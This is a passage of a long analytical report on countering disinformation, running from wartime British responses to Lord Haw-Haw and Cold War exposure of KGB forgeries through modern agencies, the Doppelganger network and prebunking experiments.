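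More British listeners turned to the German station in Hamburg in the autumn of 1940, as they had after the sinking of the *Lancastria*. Bombers were attacking British cities, and the BBC said little about where the bombs had fallen. Officials in Bristol blamed the rise on the BBC being off the air so often. The evidence is only a series of regional reports. Frightened people also look for news everywhere, so official silence may not explain the whole increase, but it explains why people chose an enemy station when they had a trusted one at home.

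### Publicity and laughter

British newspapers gave Haw-Haw extensive free publicity. In September 1939 the *Daily Mirror*'s columnist Cassandra urged everyone who could to listen to the German broadcasts because they were so funny. By June 1940 the paper's Anti-Haw-Haw League was collecting pledges not to listen and issuing stickers for readers' radio sets. The *Mirror* soon announced the first anti-Haw-Haw street, in Lewisham, and the first anti-Haw-Haw town, Woolwich.

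The League's 50,000 pledges amounted to less than 1 per cent of the BBC's estimate of regular listeners, and some who signed had probably never tuned in. The evidence that the campaign backfired is also thin. The claim that it increased the audience comes from a report from one region, six days after the launch, when France was collapsing and people were desperate for news. Doherty makes a stronger case against the press as a whole, because newspapers printed the stations' times and wavelengths for months while claiming to expose them.

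Even asking for a rebuttal could advertise a broadcast. On 20 March 1940, Captain Ramsay MP asked the Minister of Information to have the BBC "demolish these arguments objectively" (Hansard, 1940), referring to a new station that accused Jewish financiers of seeking world domination. Whatever his motive, Ramsay told the House of Commons the station's broadcast time, wavelength and signature tune.

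Mockery looked like a safer reply. The journalist who invented the name Lord Haw-Haw boasted that his newspaper had turned the broadcaster into "a harmless (and widely popular) comedian". The BBC mocked him too. Time's *Lord Haw-Haw, the humbug of Hamburg* quotes a BBC rhyme about him that ended "but pipes down when our planes are near". The joke was based on a fact that anyone with a radio could check, since German transmitters went silent during British air raids to keep the bombers from navigating by them.

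Mass-Observation, a research organization that recorded everyday British life and opinion, was less sure that laughter did any good. In March 1940 it reported a "striking" difference between people's own view of Haw-Haw and what they supposed everyone else thought. Calling him funny was the stock response, and it could hide private unease. The BBC's survey probably picked up the same habit. It asked why people in general listened, and 58 per cent chose the answer that his news was so fantastic it was funny. This shows what people thought it normal to say, and a ministry that relied on such answers would have overestimated how safe listeners were from his influence.

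### Fast, short and funny

Taiwan's government has a policy of answering rumours quickly and with humour. Its ministries aim for what officials call "2-2-2", usually described as a reply within 20 minutes, in no more than 200 characters, with two pictures. In February 2020, shoppers began hoarding toilet paper after a rumour spread that mask factories were using up its raw material. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, published a cartoon of himself wiggling his bottom, captioned with a reminder that everyone has only one. The picture included a table showing that masks and toilet paper are made of different materials from different places.

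Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, later said that the panic buying died down within a day or two. The cartoon may have worked, but hoarding also tends to stop once shops refill their shelves, and Tang offered no comparison with people who had not seen it. The 20-minute limit suits claims about facts a ministry already knows, such as where paper pulp comes from, but it would be reckless for claims about who runs an anonymous account. Meeting it also requires somebody on duty with the authority to publish, which the BBC lacked after Scapa Flow.

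French Response, the French foreign ministry's English-language account on X, has taken humour further. It started in the late summer of 2025 and its staff include diplomats and former journalists, according to The Local's *The French diplomatic account trolling Russian and the US online* (2026). Its tone is blunt. When a prominent supporter of President Trump criticized France for opposing American demands for Greenland, the account answered "Colonialism doesn't work – trust us", Rose reported in *France's viral plan to take on Trump with pithy social media blitz* (2026).

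Other replies contain evidence. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *France's 'French Response' uses memes and sarcasm to fight disinformation on X*, describes the account's first post, which answered a claim by the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, that Hamas left hostage negotiations because France announced it would recognize a Palestinian state. French Response posted a timeline showing that Israeli officials had reported the collapse of the talks before the announcement. The account also answered a viral video that used doctored emails to link President Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In a few sarcastic lines, it pointed out that the newspaper article behind the story did not exist and that Russian networks were spreading the story.

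The most popular post was a joke that corrected nothing. On 11 January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, shared figures on British prosecutions of social media users and asked why the British government was "so fascist". French Response replied with a well-known photograph of Musk at a political rally, turning the accusation back on him. According to To Vima's *The sickest burns on the internet right now are coming from French*, the post drew 8.3 million views and helped raise the account from about 12,000 followers to more than 185,000. Unlike the Taiwanese cartoon, which used a joke to get people to look at a table, the post offered only the joke. It didn't discuss the prosecutions, so it gave anyone who believed that Britain was jailing its critics no reason to reconsider.

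The foreign ministry's figures for the account's reach differ. Nilsson-Julien reports about 15 million impressions a week, or roughly 65 million a month, while To Vima reports 35 million views a month. The two figures may cover different periods or measure different things. The Musk photograph alone drew views equal to almost a quarter of the lower monthly figure. BFBS Creative's *Meme Diplomacy* reports that the account passed 200,000 followers within eight months.

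These numbers don't show who the viewers were. The ministry's spokesman, Pascal Confavreux, wants to reach people "who hear only manipulated information", but sarcasm in English about Elon Musk may mostly attract people who already dislike him. Ruslan Trad, a security researcher, told Nilsson-Julien that officials who copy trolls risk making democratic institutions look no better than the people they are answering. Neither his warning nor the ministry's optimism has been tested. The ministry could test both cheaply by showing volunteers, at random, a hostile post alone, with a factual reply, or with a joke. A week later, it could ask them what they believed and how much they trusted France.

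Confavreux also said the account was meant to deter attacks. In October 2026 France's foreign minister was still accusing Musk of orchestrating online harassment of European leaders, according to Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). By then Musk had 241.5 million followers, over a thousand times French Response's reported following that spring. He does not seem to have been deterred, though nobody can know how he would have behaved without the account.

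### Without a shared channel or a trusted voice

Early in the war Britain had only one home radio programme, which World Radio History's *BBC at War* compares to a country with a single newspaper. Birkett could therefore reach listeners just before they switched to the German broadcast from Hamburg. No government has such a slot today. The nearest equivalent is a reply underneath a hostile post, but X decides how many of the post's readers see it, and the French government account French Response is often arguing with X's owner. Governments cannot reply publicly underneath material that spreads through private messages or a chatbot's answers.

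The BBC also relied on listeners knowing its voices. On 30 May 1940, according to the Ministry of Information's *Policy Committee* (1940), officials discussed whether to warn the public that the enemy might broadcast false news on BBC wavelengths. Ogilvie saw little need for a warning yet, and the committee decided only to have one drafted. In July the previously anonymous newsreaders began to give their names so that listeners could immediately recognize "the authentic voice of BBC broadcasting", according to Audioboom's *Frank Phillips*. The main result was so much fan mail that the BBC opened a department to handle it, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Big Fan Mail for Five BBC News Readers*.

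That precaution would now help a forger, because software can copy a voice from recordings, and a newsreader or a prime minister has left hours of them in public. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian television station's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Zelensky quickly answered with his own video. His task was easier because the forgery was crude. If it had been better, his face and voice would have proved nothing, and viewers would have had to rely on the denial's appearance on accounts where he had been posting throughout the war.

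A government can prepare for this by telling the public and broadcasters in advance where its leader's statements will appear. It should name more than one place, since hackers can take over an official account as easily as a television station's website. The rule about speed matters even more here than for an ordinary rumour, because people may act on a false order within minutes.

One of the Ministry's methods, the public meeting, would be very hard to fake. *Information at War* (Eliot, 2019) counts more than 160,000 meetings organized by the Ministry between 1940 and the end of the war. Ministry officials believed that people trusted a speaker they could question more than print they knew censors had read. In 1940 audiences often asked whether official information was reliable, especially the Air Ministry's statistics. Because the audience chooses the questions, they can stray from the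 topic. After the novelist Bernard Newman spoke for an hour in Northumbria on Mediterranean strategy, one man asked whether the blind should have to pay rates for street lights. Meetings are also slow and reach a few hundred people at most.

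## Exposing who is behind a false story

Lord Haw-Haw broadcast on German stations, so his British listeners knew whom he worked for. The Soviet security service, the KGB, preferred to place its stories in other people's newspapers, so anyone who wanted to answer them had to trace their source first. In the 1980s a part-time committee of American officials, the Active Measures Working Group, routinely traced such stories and published its findings. Its admirers credit it with making Mikhail Gorbachev give up one of the KGB's most successful lies, though the timing suggests he had other reasons too.

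### A committee without a budget

"Active measures" was the Soviet term for deceptive operations to influence people abroad, from forged letters to front organizations. By the late 1970s the US government had almost stopped answering them. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) quotes the diplomat Dennis Kux on the usual view at the State Department: "We don't want to dignify that kind of stuff with a comment."

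Kux became the group's first chairman in 1981. The CIA knew more about the subject, but senior people there wanted the State Department in charge because the public would find its reports more credible. The other members came from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the US Information Agency (USIA), which handled American publicity abroad. Arms control officials and others joined later. The group met once a week at most and had no budget of its own. Fewer than 20 people, all part-time, worked on its public reports, which cost a few thousand dollars to produce.

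Members called their routine "report, analyze, publicize". USIA's overseas offices sent in every forgery and planted newspaper story they came across. Analysts in Washington compared each one with the CIA's computerized file of forgeries and with what KGB defectors had told them. Then the group published its findings. Its first report, in October 1981, was four pages long, and the State Department distributed 14,000 copies.

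From 1983, members also toured abroad. They typically spent Monday at the American embassy and Tuesday with local intelligence officers and journalists, then flew to the next country on Wednesday and started again. By late 1985 they had visited more than 20 countries. Lucian Heichler, Kux's successor, told Congress about an Austrian publication that had received an anonymous document and checked with the US embassy in Vienna before printing it. The Austrian press then reported the document as a forgery. This is a single case, told by an interested party, but it shows how exposure can work by teaching editors to check their sources, even if no reader changes their mind.

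The group was so small that it depended heavily on a few people. One analyst, David Hertzberg, wrote almost all of its short bulletins, and output fell after the State Department moved Kux to another post in January 1984. In the group's last years, Robert Hanssen, who was spying for the Soviets, represented the FBI at some meetings.

### What counted as proof

At one of the group's early press conferences, an official from TASS, the Soviet news agency, picked its analysis apart. Kux called it his "bleakest day in the Foreign Service". From then on he wanted the evidence for every public accusation to be good enough to "get a grand jury indictment". An American grand jury needs only probable cause, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required at trial, and it normally hears only the prosecutor's side.

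Analysts first asked whether a document was well made enough to be Soviet, since Libyan forgers and lone cranks usually did worse work. Next they looked for mistakes in numbering, classification marks and spelling. Forged cables, supposedly from the US embassy in Rome, blamed America for the 1981 shooting of Pope John Paul II, and their spelling of "Brasilia" looked like a transliteration from Russian. Finally, the analysts considered whom the message was meant to hurt.

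Such clues can show that a document is false without showing who made it. The US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) concedes that the source of most forgeries "cannot be absolutely determined". To attribute them, it relies on defectors' accounts, the readiness of Soviet media to repeat the forgeries, and the fact that their contents served Soviet interests.

That last argument nearly embarrassed the group in 1983, when somebody circulated a tape of an invented conversation between President Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. Members almost told a CBS journalist that the Soviets were behind it, but held back because the tape did more damage to Thatcher than to Reagan. In January 1984 the British band Crass admitted making the tape in a recording studio.

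The evidence was much better for a forged letter that surfaced in Washington in August 1986. In it, a USIA official appeared to tell Senator David Durenberger of a plan to exaggerate the Chernobyl nuclear accident by having contacts in the European media spread reports of 2,000 to 3,000 victims. The official had written a real letter on an unrelated subject, and a Czechoslovak diplomat had received a copy with a unique mark. The forger copied the letterhead and signature from that copy and left the mark in place. The diplomat later admitted sending the copy to Prague.

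The mark proved which copy the forger had used, and the diplomat's admission showed where that copy had gone. Neither proved that Moscow had ordered the forgery, and the US State Department claimed only that the forgery originated in the Soviet bloc.

Sometimes the group could not make its proof public. In July 1984 African Olympic committees received letters, supposedly from the Ku Klux Klan, threatening their athletes at the Los Angeles Games. An FBI source inside the KGB had helped to produce them. Revealing his role might have got him killed, so the FBI agreed to release only some of what he had told it. No African country withdrew its athletes, but outsiders could not examine the best evidence for the accusation against the KGB.

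Politics could also keep a forgery out of the group's reports. According to Schoen and Lamb, Israeli officials gave the mayor of New York a forged transcript of talks between the US defense secretary and the Saudi government. When the group drafted a statement for the State Department's spokesman, Kux recalled, "We were basically told to 'go away and shut up.'" A bureau that exposes only its opponents' forgeries can mislead people about who forges documents, even if every exposure is accurate.

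### The story that America made AIDS

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, printed a letter in which an anonymous "well-known American scientist" claimed that AIDS came from the Pentagon's experiments with biological weapons at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The location made the story easier to believe. The Harvard Crimson reported that Fort Detrick had been the Army's biological warfare centre until 1969 and that some AIDS research now took place there.

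The KGB built on an existing suspicion. Geissler and Sprinkle's *Disinformation squared* (2013) traces the earliest identifiable versions to the West. The historian Douglas Selvage, interviewed in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, points out that some gay Americans were already accusing their government in 1983. Many Black Americans also found the idea plausible. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service had studied Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without giving them effective treatment. The KGB added Fort Detrick to the story and spread it abroad.

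The letter drew little notice for two years. Then, on 7 September 1985, the KGB told Bulgarian state security in a telegram that it was running a campaign to blame AIDS on secret American experiments. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, by Selvage and Christopher Nehring, includes the telegram. On 30 October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the charges, citing the *Patriot* but leaving out the date, so that they looked new. An American diplomat in New Delhi asked the *Patriot*'s editor about the letter, but he could not recall it. The Soviet embassy in Bangladesh then wrote to the Americans and gave the month of publication.

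Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Berlin, then took up the story. He and his wife Lilli argued that genetic engineers had made the AIDS virus in 1977 by combining a sheep virus with a human one. A brochure of their work circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe in 1986, and the East German security service, the Stasi, claimed to have helped copy and distribute it. Soviet-bloc media repeatedly described Segal as French.

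The US State Department then followed one interview with Segal around the world.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October 1986 | The *Sunday Express* in London interviewed Segal |
| 31 October and 9 November | *The Times* and the *Sunday Telegraph* refuted him |
| 14 November | A Spanish magazine printed excerpts from the interview |
| 1 February 1987 | *Diario Popular* in Argentina took the story from the Spanish magazine |
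| About 7 February | TASS reported the story, naming *Diario Popular* as its source |
| 7 February | *Diario Popular* retracted it, while the *Concord* in Nigeria and Sudan's news agency carried the TASS version |

A reader of the *Concord* saw a report from Buenos Aires. Nothing in it connected the story to East Berlin or indicated that two London newspapers had refuted it three months earlier. TASS was well placed to hide such connections because it had bureaus in 66 developing countries, where many newspapers could not afford the Western agencies.

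The Americans exposed the route the story had taken and rebutted its scientific claims. Researchers had not cloned or sequenced either of the two viruses in Segal's account before 1983, so nobody could have spliced them together in 1977. Stored blood samples also showed that people in Africa had carried the AIDS virus since at least 1956.

The best witness against the story was Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet Union's leading AIDS expert. At a Paris conference in June 1986, a reporter asked him whether the United States had developed the AIDS virus. He called the question ridiculous and added, "Perhaps it was the Martians." Like the Republican who denied the rumour about "death panels", he had no political reason to help the other side.

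None of this stopped the story from spreading. The CIA's *The Continuing Soviet Disinformation Blitz* (1987) found in July that newspapers in over 60 countries had run it. Schoen and Lamb report that over the whole of 1987 it appeared more than 40 times in the Soviet-controlled press and was republished or broadcast in over 80 countries and 30 languages. These figures measure how widely the story appeared, but nobody knows how many people believed it.

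### What Moscow did in 1987

The group devoted a chapter of its August 1987 report to the AIDS story. In October, Gorbachev produced an underlined copy during talks in Moscow with US Secretary of State George Shultz and complained that the report amounted to "nourishing hatred" for the Soviet Union. Shultz had not read the report, but he refused to apologize for it. On 30 October the Soviet Union promised to disavow the AIDS story, and in November Soviet scientists did so in the official media.

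This sequence is the main evidence that exposure worked, but Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the United States. The Soviet *Minutes of a Conversation* (1987), which dates the talks to 23 October, opens with him telling Shultz that relations were "becoming dynamic". Six weeks later, in Washington, he signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

Before the group published its report, the United States had also pressed the Soviet Union to drop the story. According to Hi-story Lessons, a senior USIA official threatened in the summer of 1987 to suspend cooperation on AIDS research unless the disinformation stopped, and the Soviet side promised that it would. The Soviet Union had AIDS patients of its own by then, so losing that cooperation would have been a real loss.

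Gorbachev made his broadest promise to Charles Wick, the head of USIA, telling him that there would be no more disinformation and that it was going to be "a new day". Schoen and Lamb place this only days after the argument with Shultz. Hi-story Lessons places the "new day" remark at the Washington summit in December, after the Americans had shown Gorbachev evidence that the story was still in use. If the December date is right, the October promise had not stopped the story, and Gorbachev made the stronger one when he had a treaty to protect.

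### Did exposure raise the cost?

Schoen and Lamb conclude that the group made disinformation more politically damaging to Moscow. But their own figures show no drop in forgeries before 1987. The group detected 4 Soviet forgeries in 1980, 7 in 1981, 9 in 1982 and 12 in 1983. The CIA put the usual rate at 10 to 15 a year and the rate for 1986–87 at about 20. Part of the rise may reflect better detection, but nothing suggests that six years of exposure had discouraged the KGB.

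Schoen and Lamb also count rising Soviet spending as a success for the group. American estimates put Soviet spending on active measures at $3 billion to $4 billion a year in the early 1980s, and some insiders believed that it later grew three- to fivefold. By this reasoning, either a fall or a rise in Soviet activity would show that the group had succeeded. The figures are guesses, and Moscow had other reasons to spend, such as its campaign against new American missiles in Europe. Much of the history also rests on interviews with the group's members, who would naturally remember their work as important.

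Elsewhere the two historians make a smaller claim that the evidence supports better. They argue that the group's work brought Gorbachev's decision forward, though they accept that he might have reached the same conclusion without it. The KGB kept going as long as its leaders did not mind the quarrel. Once they wanted a treaty and medical cooperation, the group's reports gave American negotiators a documented list of what had to stop. Exposure therefore worked as part of a bargain, but it also caused trouble in Washington. According to one well-placed source, Shultz came home irritated and ordered his staff not to produce another such report.

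Some Soviet falsehoods continued after the bargain, and the AIDS story kept circulating. West German television showed a documentary featuring the Segals three times in 1989, and Channel Four broadcast it in Britain in 1990. The Stasi told its Bulgarian partners that it had secretly helped to pay for the film, but the film-makers deny any link with the Stasi. In 1992 Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's part in the campaign, yet in February 2018 the French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was still citing Segal.

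The worst consequences may have been in South Africa. Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, came to believe several conspiracy theories about AIDS, including the KGB's story about Fort Detrick. The MIT Press Reader cites an estimate that the resulting delay in treatment contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths. No one can say what share of these the KGB's story caused, since Mbeki believed other theories too. But a disavowal in the Soviet press in 1987 had clearly not reached everyone who heard the story later.

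Basic questions remain unanswered even though some archives have opened. A Stasi officer boasted to the Bulgarians that his service had drawn Segal into the research, but Segal always said he had started on his own. The Stasi's foreign branch lost or destroyed about 90 per cent of its files in 1989 and 1990. Most accounts also use the wrong name for the operation, "Infektion", which comes from the recollection of a former officer who did not work on it directly. The name in the files is "Denver".

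### Judging articles or tracing networks

Ward, Pierson and Beyer (2019), in *Formative Battles*, call Cold War methods "largely inapplicable" today because the internet has multiplied the number of speakers and broken up the audience. The routine itself has survived, though. Several bodies still collect suspicious material, analyse it and publish what they find. They differ in what they try to prove, and an accusation can go as far as any of these four points:

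1. A claim is false.
2. Accounts or websites that pretend to be independent have the same operator.
3. A particular company or person is that operator.
4. A government ordered or paid for the work.

Fact-checking is enough for the first. The second needs technical traces such as shared servers, and the last two usually need business records, leaks or intelligence. A bureau gets into trouble when it claims more than its evidence shows.

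The EU's East StratCom Task Force has run EUvsDisinfo, a public database, since 2015. Each entry summarizes a published claim that matches a pro-Kremlin message and explains what is wrong with it. An entry does not show that the outlet has any link with Russia. In early 2018 three Dutch outlets, GeenStijl, The Post Online and the regional newspaper *De Gelderlander*, found their articles in the database and went to court. The task force removed the entries and the outlets dropped the case. The Dutch parliament still called on its government to press for the site's closure, but the site stayed open.

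The outlets had a good point, because comparing an article with the facts does not show that its author meant to deceive anyone. The label was also harder to dismiss because it came from a public authority. Britain's new National Centre for Information Defence already faces coordinated accusations of censorship and, as EU DisinfoLab notes, calls for the government to state what it will and will not do. The Dutch case suggests that one limit could be a public promise not to list domestic journalists for what their articles say.

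Viginum, the French agency, avoids this problem by looking for the operator. In February 2024 it described 193 websites of the Pravda network, which it called Portal Kombat. The sites took their material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. Viginum linked them through shared servers, page designs and code, and days later it named a web company in Crimea. Other investigators could check many of these traces themselves, which they could not do with the FBI's source in the KGB.

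In France, ministers rather than the agency decide whether to accuse a foreign government. This separation is sensible because a diplomatic dispute then need not cast doubt on the technical findings. But publishing the report did not shrink the Pravda network. In April 2024 the European Digital Media Observatory, a group of researchers and fact-checkers, found that the network had since added sites aimed at more EU countries.

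### What AI developers can see

When operators use a chatbot, the company that runs it can read their instructions as well as the finished article, which is evidence no earlier investigator had. The instructions may include requests for a fake journalist's biography, a translation, and a progress report. OpenAI learned this way in October 2026 that Russian operators were reporting on their work to their superiors. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts and decide when each should comment on or like a post.

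The developer can also close the accounts immediately, without a court order. The operators then lose access to the model, although they can open new accounts or switch to a model that runs on their own computers. Once an account is closed, the developer can no longer see what its user is doing, so investigators may learn more by waiting, though the campaign may do harm in the meantime.

Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Developers publish selected prompts and sometimes lists of websites, but not the full conversations or the customer records that connect an account to a country. They also have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. Kux's colleagues from other agencies could at least challenge his conclusions before he published them. Developers could give a few independent researchers confidential access to the evidence behind an accusation and let them publish whether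 they agree.

### Doppelganger and the limits of exposure

Few influence operations have been exposed as much as Doppelganger. Its Russian operators registered web addresses that resembled those of real newspapers, copied the papers' layouts, and filled the pages with invented articles against Ukraine and its allies. They used social media accounts and advertisements to send readers to the fake sites. EU DisinfoLab and Qurium, a Swedish foundation that investigates web hosting, exposed the network in September 2022, when it had cloned at least 17 outlets, including *Bild* and *The Guardian*.

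It took two more years to establish publicly who was responsible. EU DisinfoLab found signs of Russian involvement but did not name an operator. In December 2022 Meta named two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Struktura. France publicly accused Russia in June 2023, and the EU imposed sanctions on both companies the next month. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains and released an FBI affidavit, which drew on internal company documents to allege that Russia's presidential administration had directed the work.

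The operators kept registering new domains after each of these points, and Meta was still reporting on them in 2026. Exposure still made some of their work harder. Meta reported in 2024 that they had stopped linking directly to cloned news sites from its platforms because the company kept blocking the links. They carried on elsewhere, particularly on X. The practical gains therefore depended on how much effort each company put into using the published addresses to block the network.

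In September 2024 European news organizations reported on a large leak of the Social Design Agency's internal files. The political scientist Thomas Rid studied the files and argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the agency had collected Western investigations of its work and presented them to its funders as proof of success. James Pamment and Darejan Tsurtsumia, researchers at Lund University, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Few people read the agency's cloned pages, but it could still point to the ministers and newspapers it had alarmed.

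Investigators still had good reason to publish. Without exposure there would have been no sanctions or blocked links, and a contractor that needs more money will count almost anything as a success, as the Stasi did with the film. But the leak shows that a report's tone matters. Investigators who state an operation's small audience in the first paragraph give its managers less to boast about. If hardly anyone has seen the material, investigators can send the evidence privately to the web hosts, advertising companies and platforms that can act on it, and publish later.

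Doppelganger also shows why the 1987 bargain is hard to repeat. Russia was already under heavy sanctions because of its war in Ukraine, so its government had little left to lose from another accusation. Cull and colleagues add that a government can now have third parties produce its fakes, which makes attribution harder. When investigators name a contractor, the government can deny any connection or hire another one.

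### When the mistakes disappear

Many of the Active Measures Working Group's clues were language mistakes. A forged speech by the US defense secretary used "prevalence" where its author apparently meant "superiority", and the grammar of the Ku Klux Klan letters suggested a Russian writer. A language model corrects such errors without being asked. It can also add them on request, so a forger anywhere could produce English that reads as if a Russian had written it. Such mistakes are therefore now poor evidence of where a text came from, and their absence does not show that it is genuine.

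Proving that AI generated a voice or an article does little to identify who is behind it, because propagandists, advertisers and schoolchildren use the same models. The method that solved the Durenberger case has also become less reliable. It relied on a mark that survived because the forger copied a real sheet of paper, and a forger who had software redraw the letterhead would probably have left the mark out.

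Operators still have to open accounts, rent servers, register domains and pay for advertisements. These steps leave records of telephone numbers, login times, internet addresses and card or cryptocurrency payments. Operators can disguise these details, but they have to do so every time, and one careless login can connect two supposedly separate outlets. Platforms, banks and domain registrars hold the records, so a bureau needs their cooperation or a court order to see them.

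New fronts are also much cheaper to set up than they were. The KGB needed the *Patriot*, a real newspaper with an editor and readers, to launch the AIDS story. An operator can now generate a news site and a staff of invented reporters in an afternoon, and a new domain costs a few dollars. Naming such a site does its owner little damage. Investigators should try to identify the companies, managers and payment channels behind it, which are harder to replace.

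Identifying the forger takes time, and a forgery may need an answer the same day. Within the hour, the person whose name is on a forged letter can usually deny writing it. A bureau can publish that denial at once, say that it does not yet know who forged the letter, and accuse somebody only when the records support the accusation.

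## Preparing audiences before a false story arrives

A denial published within the hour still reaches some people after they have read the forgery, and the benefit of a correction often fades. Prebunking is meant to prepare people before they see the false story. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes two kinds. Issue-based prebunking warns people about a specific claim they are likely to see, such as a story that voting machines are switching votes. Technique-based prebunking trains people to spot a method that can be used on any topic, such as blaming a complicated problem on one group.

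A warning works only if somebody can predict the false claim. Training people doesn't require that, but they have to remember the training and apply it on their own. Most of the large recent trials tested training, and the gains were small and may last only a day or two.

### Seven devices for American schools

Clyde Miller, a former newspaper reporter working at Columbia University's Teachers College, founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in 1937 with money from department store owner Edward Filene. According to CJR's *Fighting disinformation with media literacy—in 1939* (2018), Miller said there were three ways to deal with propaganda: suppress it, answer it or analyse it. He thought suppression was undemocratic and feared that counter-propaganda often deepened divisions, so the Institute chose analysis.

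The Institute's *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) argued that propaganda fools people "chiefly because we don't recognize it when we see it". It listed seven devices, which Sproule's *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (2001) traces to Miller's college lectures.

| Device | What the propagandist does |
|---|---|
| Name calling | Gives a person or idea a hated label, such as "communist" |
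| Glittering generalities | Links a programme to a word nobody opposes, such as "freedom" |
| Transfer | Borrows the prestige of a respected symbol, such as a flag |
| Testimonial | Cites the support of an admired person or organization |
| Plain folks | Presents a leader as an ordinary person |
| Card stacking | Overstates some facts and leaves out others |
| Bandwagon | Tells people that everybody else has already joined |

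The list was easy to teach. Pupils at a Bronx high school wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". Within a few years, an estimated one million schoolchildren were using the Institute's methods.

Some lessons went well beyond the list of propaganda devices. Hobbs and McGee's *Teaching about Propaganda* describes how a New York English teacher, Helen Davis, gave her class a letter defending Hitler that a student had published in *Scholastic* magazine. The pupils checked its facts, wrote replies and sent the best ones to the magazine. Spotting the devices alone could not have shown them whether the letter was true, because honest people use the same devices. A doctor who recommends a vaccine is giving a testimonial, and an honest politician may talk about freedom.

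Teachers complained that pupils who studied propaganda became "cynical and 'smarty'". Miller replied that perhaps two pupils in 50 became cynical for a while, while most came to value democracy more. That sounds like an impression rather than a measurement. But he agreed that detecting propaganda without going further could be "worse than useless". The Institute also asked pupils to examine how family, religion and neighbourhood had shaped their own opinions.

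As war approached, these complaints became a political problem, because the Institute analysed British propaganda as well as German. The columnist Max Lerner accused it of creating a "nation of amateur detectives" who suspected every warning about Hitler, and said that the resulting "universal skepticism" helped the Nazis. In January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, the Institute announced that it was suspending its work. It explained in its farewell bulletin that opponents of the government's war effort could misuse its analyses.

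Sproule thinks this change in political mood did more to discredit the devices than any flaw in the teaching. But he also reports that experimenters soon found the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing attitudes. This finding is a more serious objection than Lerner's because it suggests people can recognize a trick and still fall for it.

### McGuire's inoculation

The psychologist William McGuire tried to protect particular beliefs instead of teaching people to recognize tricks. His inoculation theory compares persuasion to a virus: a weak dose prepares people to resist a stronger one. He and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first experiment in 1961. They chose truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, because people seldom hear anyone attack them and so have no defence ready. The treatment has three steps:

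1. Warn people that somebody may attack the belief, either openly or by letting them see that arguments against it exist.
2. Show them a weakened form of the attack.
3. Refute it.

Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Sixty Years Later* (2023) with 679 students at Dutch universities. One group read essays that raised and refuted arguments against antibiotics and against investing in education. Another read only arguments in favour of both, and a third read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack on both.

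On a 15-point scale, belief then fell by 2.22 points among students who had read nothing, 2.40 among those who had read only favourable arguments, and 1.40 among inoculated students. Inoculation therefore prevented a little over a third of the fall, while favourable arguments prevented none of it. The inoculated students had started slightly lower, perhaps because they had just read objections, so their final belief was only 0.6 points higher than that of students who had read nothing. On antibiotics alone, the inoculated students' belief did not fall reliably less than that of students who had read nothing.

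This is good evidence for McGuire's procedure, but not for technique training, which goes by the same name. Fransen and colleagues point out that McGuire gave people arguments on the topic itself. Someone who has only learned to recognize scapegoating has no new facts to help them resist it.

### Prebunking on YouTube

In 2022 the psychologist Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, some of them at Google, published tests of five cartoons, each about 90 seconds long. The cartoons taught viewers to spot emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks. In the laboratory, they improved viewers' recognition of these techniques by about 0.50 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

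The researchers then ran two of the cartoons as advertisements on YouTube and, within a day, asked some viewers to name the technique in a headline. In total, 22,632 users took part. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports the strongest result for the false-choice cartoon, with a Cohen's h (a measure of the difference between two proportions) of 0.13. If half of the people who had not seen the cartoon answered correctly, an effect of that size would mean that about 56.5 per cent of those who had seen it did. The researchers could not tell whether these viewers later believed or shared fewer falsehoods.

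Google and its partners used the same approach before the 2024 European elections, in a campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Three months later, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues tested the campaign's three videos on 19,735 people aged 45 or over, and reported the results in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026). The videos covered scapegoating, taking information out of context, and discrediting opponents. Participants watched one of them or, for comparison, highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, then judged a set of posts.

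The 50-second versions made people better at rating manipulative posts as more manipulative than honest ones, by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. An improvement of 0.10 means the average viewer did better than about 54 per cent of the comparison group, who watched Messi. Viewers improved more at naming the technique, by 0.20 to 0.38 standard deviations. Their willingness to share manipulative posts hardly changed, though it rose slightly after the scapegoating video.

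These results come from a team that included staff of Google and of Moonshot, which helped to make the videos, so they are unlikely to understate the benefit. They also measure what people could do a few minutes after watching. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the effect of the 2022 emotional-language cartoon decayed within 48 hours. If a government showed such a video a month before polling day, little of the effect would probably remain by the vote. The government would need to keep paying to repeat the lesson.

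### From the quiz to the feed

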